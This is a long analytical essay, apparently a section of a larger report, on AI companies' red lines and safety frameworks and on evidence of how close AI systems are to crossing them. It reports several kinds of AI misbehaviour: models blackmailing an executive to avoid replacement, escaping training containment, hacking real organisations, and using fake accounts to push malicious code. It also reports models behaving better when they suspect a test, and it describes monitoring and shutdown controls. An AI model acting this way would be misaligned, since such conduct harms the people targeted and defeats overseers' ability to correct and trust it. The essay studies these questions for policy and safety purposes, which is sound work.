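Anthropic has since replaced AI R&D-5. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also crosses if overall AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one year. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, through more computing power and better methods, double the pace would make it 81 times more effective, not 18.

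In the July version, Anthropic also says that the second test looks only at the overall pace of progress. If progress without AI would have fallen to a third of its old pace, and AI systems triple it back to the old pace, the test is not met, even though two thirds of the progress depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that progress might continue at the same pace, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

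| | Sign of danger | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | To halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Two years of progress in one | Not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | Models that can replace all its researchers, or double the earlier pace of progress | To delay if it is clearly ahead, or if it needs to match rivals that all have strong safeguards |

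Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) before continuing it. This requirement would apply whatever the model could do, so it would cover more than the old thresholds. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put it into practice.

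### Smaller revisions

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold much like the Beijing red line, for AI systems that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require stronger safeguards.

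The same revision dropped a sixfold safety margin between tested models and the danger level, because testing methods were not advanced enough to justify a precise figure. It also allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, about a week before the standard first applied to a model.

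Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change and also added some thresholds, including the first one for AI research. Some of the original lines were probably set too early, as a ban on GPT-3 would have been. But Anthropic decided which limits were mistakes while also being the company that had to meet them.

The central promise did work once, in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on its stronger protections against weapons misuse instead of moving the threshold.

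### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced Version 2.2 on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company would respond more flexibly instead of tying itself "to the mast".

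Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, but that ruling that level out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Reaching it would not have automatically triggered a pause, but Anthropic dropped the promise just as its tests were becoming less able to show that its models were below the next threshold.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Semafor reported that one executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

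This is a serious argument, but it depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself. If they all believe it, none of them pauses, as in the two-lab race described earlier. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises worthless. In Anthropic's defence, openly withdrawing a promise is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it in a crisis.

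The current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good.

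Neither situation seems likely soon, because OpenAI and Google are close competitors and keep much of their work secret. In the more likely case, in which some rivals are both close and careless, Anthropic may carry on, though it says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and a separate trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create.

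### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to give up two limits on how the American military could use Claude. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, with a contract worth up to $200 million at stake.

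The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of these things, but argued that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Many people who distrust AI companies would agree with that principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life. He also thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons but did not rule out such weapons in the future, so that line was closer to a capability threshold than to a permanent ban.

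Anthropic let the deadline pass. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them up to six months to switch, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that could help foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In late March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a different law.

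Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military work. Anthropic had kept its limits despite serious consequences for the company, but the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. OpenAI said its agreement respected the same two limits, but the contract allowed all lawful uses and relied partly on existing law to restrict them. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans.

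Other companies have loosened their limits on how their AI can be used, with much less resistance. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company slowed down in August 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because there was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

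The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run and much other work on Astra were still on hold. It had also tightened the barriers between its research computers and the internet and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

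According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new procedures called for monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were to pause the training run immediately.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, the highest danger level in the company's framework. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI delayed the model and strengthened its safeguards, as the framework allowed, but has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

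The trigger failed its first known serious test on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and nobody halted the run by hand until two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under the August procedure, staff should have paused it about two hours sooner.

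OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved. It now trains frontier models without internet access, and a job stops automatically at any sign that a model has reached the internet. The company also built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

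OpenAI now has a tripwire in the strict sense, but its defences may still have gaps. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, OpenAI began letting METR and three other organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

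### Models held back without a rule

Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, Axios reported. But by late September it had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the release.

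Reports that Anthropic is holding back its next model are harder to assess. The July policy does not announce a hold on any model. It requires the company to publish a risk analysis of an unreleased model only if the company decides that certain risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed, and the company then has 30 days to publish. A developer might keep a model back because it is unfinished or too expensive to run. So even if the reports are right, they don't show that a limit set in advance is working.

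### Why some limits held

The limits that held were the ones a company could keep while continuing to build better models. Anthropic's weapons safeguards cost money and annoyed some users, and refusing the Pentagon lost it government business, but neither stopped its research. Its promise to pause could have stopped it, and Anthropic withdrew that promise before anyone could test it. Google's and OpenAI's changes to their military policies suggest that even limits that let research continue can change when a company's leaders change their minds.

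Anthropic's red lines with the Pentagon were also simple. Both sides knew what the company was refusing, and lifting the restrictions would have been an obvious retreat. A threshold for automated research involves estimates of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, so a company can revise the threshold or conclude that it hasn't reached it, without outsiders being able to dispute this.

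Announcing a limit beforehand made some difference. OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold before Astra existed, and when the first evidence arrived on 7 August, it imposed extra monitoring without waiting for certainty. Anthropic's published thresholds gave its staff a deadline for preparing safeguards. But accidents mattered at least as much. The Hugging Face attack helped cause OpenAI's first pause, and the September escape caused the second.

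Outsiders can also see when a company retreats from a written limit. Critics could compare Anthropic's old and new policies line by line, but the company did not restore its promise. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI made the final decisions throughout. A government tried to overrule them only in the Pentagon dispute, and it wanted fewer restrictions.

OpenAI's pauses are also a small test of the claim that a company that stops alone hands the lead to others. They lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI still had one of the strongest public models in November. So a leading company, at least, can pause briefly without falling far behind. A serious unsolved safety problem might require a pause of a year, which would be very different.

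### Asking for limits from outside

Both companies now say that governments or shared rules should do what a single company can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal from the same period was weaker because its independent evaluator could not block a release.

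In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation that would let the government block risky training as well as releases. The legislation would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

The power over training matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it, as the escapes by OpenAI's models showed. The waiting period is modest, lasting half to three quarters of a doubling if capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration. Testers could find some problems in that time, but a government that needed six months to decide on a response would still be too slow.

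David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning rules that serve the established companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford lawyers and tests that would burden a start-up, and a compulsory wait could make it harder for a challenger to overtake them. But Anthropic (2026) says its June framework would cover only very large developers and models capable of catastrophic harm, and a power to block training would first affect the companies with the strongest models. The criticism would be much stronger if the final law made small developers pay for the same tests or gave the leading companies a say in who gets a licence.

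OpenAI made a similar case for common limits in late November. It wants developers to show that their safeguards work before crossing each in a series of agreed thresholds, beginning with one for how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where that first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

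Companies that agree to slow down together also face a legal risk, because competitors that jointly limit output can look like a cartel. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Amodei in September to slow development, and TechSpot reported that this had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A limit set by law would largely remove that risk, and the companies could not change it on their own.

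## How close tested AI systems are to the proposed lines

Whether a company or a government sets a red line, someone has to find out how close AI systems are to crossing it. The five lines in the Beijing statement are a good standard to measure against because the scientists wrote them in early 2024, before most of the evidence existed.

### Self-copying

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half the trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. The test was fairly easy, because the weights were already on the computer and the researchers had set up no defences.

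The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published a harder set of self-replication tests in April 2025, covering 20 kinds of task, such as renting computers and moving model weights off a server. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of them but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. By the end of 2025, the best models passed about 60 percent of the institute's self-replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023.

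Some forecasters had expected self-replication between 2025 and 2027. It came slightly early if copying on instruction in an undefended test counts. A stricter standard would require a model to get its weights out of its developer's control and keep running, and there seems to be no public report of that so far. The Beijing wording is about what a system is able to do, so it is closer to the easier standard.

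### How much AI research AI now does

The Beijing scientists put self-improvement in the same red line as self-copying, but self-improvement is much harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says this has not happened yet. It also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. These figures reflect how much people rely on AI, but not how much faster research is going, since an agent can write a lot of code that adds little.

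Tests of research skill are more informative. In one Anthropic test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold one in April 2026, according to *The Research Loop*. METR gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test what Mythos Preview found. But the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident in its conclusions.

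Researchers' own impressions are weaker evidence. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers thought Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and Mythos Preview about four times. Todd doubts gains this large because METR has found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low at that point.

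In September Anthropic tried a more systematic method, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July records. Claude analyzed how staff had done them, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in each on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

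Claude rated its own contribution, so the ratings may be biased. But a constant bias could hardly explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

### How fast progress has become

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They compared progress since October 2025 with that between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

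| Basis for the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that the current acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It also found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

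Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment. METR took no payment, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. The IDAIS scientists had asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and a check like this would have helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic comes close.

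A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In the earlier example, doubling the pace meant that training became 81 times more effective in a year instead of nine times. If the normal ninefold gain comes equally from computing power and better methods, each contributes a factor of three. If computing power still contributes only a factor of three when the pace doubles, better methods must contribute a factor of 27, a gain that would normally take three years.

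Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model gives labour and computing power equal weight, so the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour, and tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten by now because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The result depends heavily on this equal weighting, which nobody has established for AI research.

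Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation is more a reason for concern than a forecast, since it assumes that no obstacles slow progress.

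Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimated speedup rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models were added. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected a speedup of no more than 1.3 this year. Someone who looked only at released models could have missed the rise, so anyone enforcing a line on self-improvement would need to see models that companies use but do not sell.

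### Is it self-improvement yet?

Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. METR's central estimate from the index is 1.9, but its confidence interval extends well to either side of 2, so the measurement doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company's own statements have moved closer to the threshold. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had already passed that mark. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

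In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. As critics of capability thresholds would predict, the company can still argue for either answer, even though it drew the line in advance and measured carefully.

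The same progress is far below the fivefold pace that OpenAI treats as a late sign of self-improvement. The Beijing line forbids a system to improve itself, whatever the pace, without "explicit human approval and assistance", and people currently supply both. Axios reported in Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, but with AI systems running experiments under human direction.

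Human approval can involve very little review, though. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' actions each week, and that people review only about 50 of them. If Claude comes to lead nearly all of the research while people read a small sample, a developer could still say that people approve and assist. The scientists in Beijing probably meant more human involvement than that, but they didn't specify it.

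In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the danger depends on how a lab uses a model as well as on how capable the model is. A lab might let a model run experiments but have its staff choose them and decide whether each new version replaces the old one. The same model would have much more control over development if it made both decisions itself. An inspector could check who makes these decisions, which is easier than estimating how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI.

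Even a clear definition of self-improvement would not show how dangerous it is. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

Eryk Salvaggio doubts that "recursive self-improvement" describes what is happening. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that benchmarks mostly consist of problems with answers a computer can check, and that developers train their models on the same kind of problem. Higher scores therefore don't show that a model can do the rest of a researcher's job. Agents that share the same training may also lack the variety that new ideas need, and in a closed loop they could converge on the same few approaches. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" refers to, since each automated step replaces one particular human judgment with one particular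 signal.

Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering but were bad at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising that an approach had failed.

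This is a good argument that nobody has built an AI system that improves itself without human help, and METR's findings on autonomous contributions support it. It is a less convincing argument against concern, because people can supply the judgment that the agents lack while the agents do nearly everything else. Progress could then keep speeding up even if no AI system improves itself alone. A red line that forbids only fully autonomous self-improvement would not cover this case.

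### Power-seeking

The second Beijing line forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence. The best-known laboratory evidence is from June 2025, when Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and found compromising facts about him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the result shows that the models could resort to blackmail under pressure but doesn't measure how often they do so in practice.

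In a 2026 test, the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security puzzle, with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

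The model sought unauthorised influence over a person, which most people would call undue. But it apparently did so to solve the puzzle, and the published accounts contain no sign that it sought lasting power. The Beijing wording doesn't distinguish between these motives. That is probably wise, since knowing the motive would not have helped the developer the model tried to influence.

### Help with weapons

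AI models can answer many questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent on a test of practical virology published in April 2025, while specialist virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own fields.

Knowledge of this kind has not yet given people a clear advantage in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial gave 153 novices harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the main set, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

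The trial's results are reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but they provide little evidence about trained biologists or today's much stronger models. The trial also measured laboratory work, whereas the Beijing line is about the ability to design weapons, where a model's knowledge may matter more. The companies have acted without waiting for proof. Anthropic turned on its stronger protections in May 2025, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

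### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the area where AI systems have come closest to an undisputed crossing of a proposed red line. The Beijing statement says that no system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own. OpenAI found that Astra could attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which is very close to the ability the statement rules out.

Several AI agents have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet, so they did not have to escape. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records and the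 fourth in a batch that the search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, Information Age magazine reported in November. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

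The scientists wrote the Beijing line to limit what AI systems are able to do, presumably so that people wouldn't have to wait for the damage. None of these incidents is known to have caused the "serious financial losses" in its wording, but someone could say the line has held so far only by reading it as a ban on damage.

### When a model suspects a test

The last Beijing line prohibits any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other lines. Much of the evidence so far concerns whether models can tell when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether its alignment was being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's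 findings that its newer models can often detect tests too, and that a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect.

Models can behave very differently when they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it said the situation was a test.

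A hypothetical example shows how this affects a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will see it misbehave in about 1.4 percent of them. If it suspects a test only 10 percent of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave there about 9 percent of the time, nearly seven times as often. The gap would shrink if the model suspected a test more often in ordinary use, but safety should not depend on a model mistaking ordinary use for a test.

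Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests like the one that went wrong. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Until someone can separate the two explanations, a better test result is only weak evidence that a model is safer.

The Beijing line doesn't mention intent. A model that behaves better under observation may not be trying to deceive anyone, but if its behaviour changes so reliably that its developers underestimate the danger, it has had the effect that the line is meant to prevent.

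Risk can also be low because a model is weak, rather than because it behaves well. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

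Even honest results are becoming less precise. METR measures a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that this figure rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 in under three months. But the test had too few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so its true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, which is wider than the three doublings between the line and the danger level in the earlier illustration.

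### Which lines have AI systems crossed?

The answer depends mostly on whether a line forbids an ability or an act, and on how strictly one reads it.

| Line | Crossed, or about to be, on this reading | No known crossing on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | Copying itself on instruction in an undefended test | Leaving its developer's control and surviving |
| Self-improvement | AI doubles the pace of progress | AI builds its successor without people's approval or help |
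| Power-seeking | Taking unauthorised access or influence to finish a task | Building up lasting power |
| Weapons | Outscoring specialists on virology questions | Greatly raising novices' success in the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Being able to attack well-protected systems alone | Causing serious financial losses alone |
| Deception | Behaving better when it suspects a test | Consistently hiding dangerous abilities on purpose |

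People have responded mainly to incidents. After its own test went wrong, the AI Security Institute stopped its most dangerous cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work at the end of September, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The same week, METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's two pauses also followed incidents.

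Tests that found a system crossing a proposed line have led to much less action. The Fudan result on self-copying did not stop anyone's work, and Anthropic had downgraded its own threshold for that ability two months earlier. METR's finding on the pace of research does not appear to have delayed anything either. Under Anthropic's current policy, crossing the threshold for automated research would not by itself require a delay.

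In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute urges governments to act on AI self-improvement before an incident forces them to. Brakel repeats UN human rights chief Volker Türk's request that countries press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. Brakel also asks governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

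## What AI researchers, policy experts and the public think of red lines

AI researchers disagree about whether governments should draw the kind of red line on self-improvement that Brakel wants. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would speed up every other danger, but the interviewees split over whether a red line would help.

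The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should "trigger a big response" from developers or governments when crossed, which is closer to a tripwire than to a permanent ban. They also asked some interviewees about a treaty, much like the Beijing line, under which AI systems could not copy or improve themselves autonomously.

Nineteen of the 25 said enough to be counted as in favour, unsure or opposed:

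| Where they worked | Interviewed | Counted on red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 7 | 6 |
| Formerly at frontier AI companies | 4 | 3 |
| Universities | 9 | 5 |
| Other companies | 3 | 3 |
| Nonprofits | 2 | 2 |

Academics were the least likely to take a clear position, perhaps because many had hardly considered the question. Researchers at frontier companies said they discussed self-improvement regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement, but one academic said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Every objection to red lines that Field and colleagues attribute to a particular interviewee came from a current or former frontier researcher or someone at a nonprofit. So at least some of the doubts come from people who know the technology well and take the danger seriously.

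### What worried the interviewees

Even supporters of red lines saw problems with definition, enforcement and timing.

A precise line, such as a benchmark score, can miss the danger it is meant to prevent. If governments forbade any AI system that can complete a 40-hour research task, a lab could still start a runaway cycle with many copies of a weaker one. Vaguer wording is hard to apply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions, finds it unclear what would count as meaningful human approval.

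A frontier researcher expected that getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare", and some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That objection is strong if a rule covers everyone with a computer, but weaker if it covers only a few companies with enormous data centres. Inspectors would still need access to those companies. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear forecast, half expected developers to keep the models most useful for AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release.

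As GPT-2 illustrated, red lines are hard to time because they block useful work if drawn too early and are useless if drawn too late. A frontier researcher thought any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former frontier researcher was more favorable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Part of their appeal is that companies can't easily argue their way around a simple rule.

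Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, though they often said so without being asked directly. Governments need to see what companies are doing to enforce a red line, but that information doesn't settle what to do next. METR's review of Anthropic, for example, was a success for transparency but doesn't appear to have slowed anyone down.

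A much larger group of AI company employees has since asked for the means to slow AI research, without setting a red line for when to use them. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, counts 1,224 signatures on a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, put the number above 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. The signatures are good evidence that concern inside the companies is widespread, but they don't show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

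### How representative the interviews are

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 of them, about 14 percent, took part. They found seven through published work on subjects such as self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Some of the contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. The interviewers looked for dissenters, but people who had already thought about runaway AI progress were still much more likely to be in the sample. The result of 20 out of 25 is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

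The sample also provides little evidence about views in China. One professor there reported that people on Chinese social media considered an intelligence explosion years away, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from AI. If that view is common, China might agree to a red line on AI self-improvement because it would be giving up little, or it might see no point in negotiating one.

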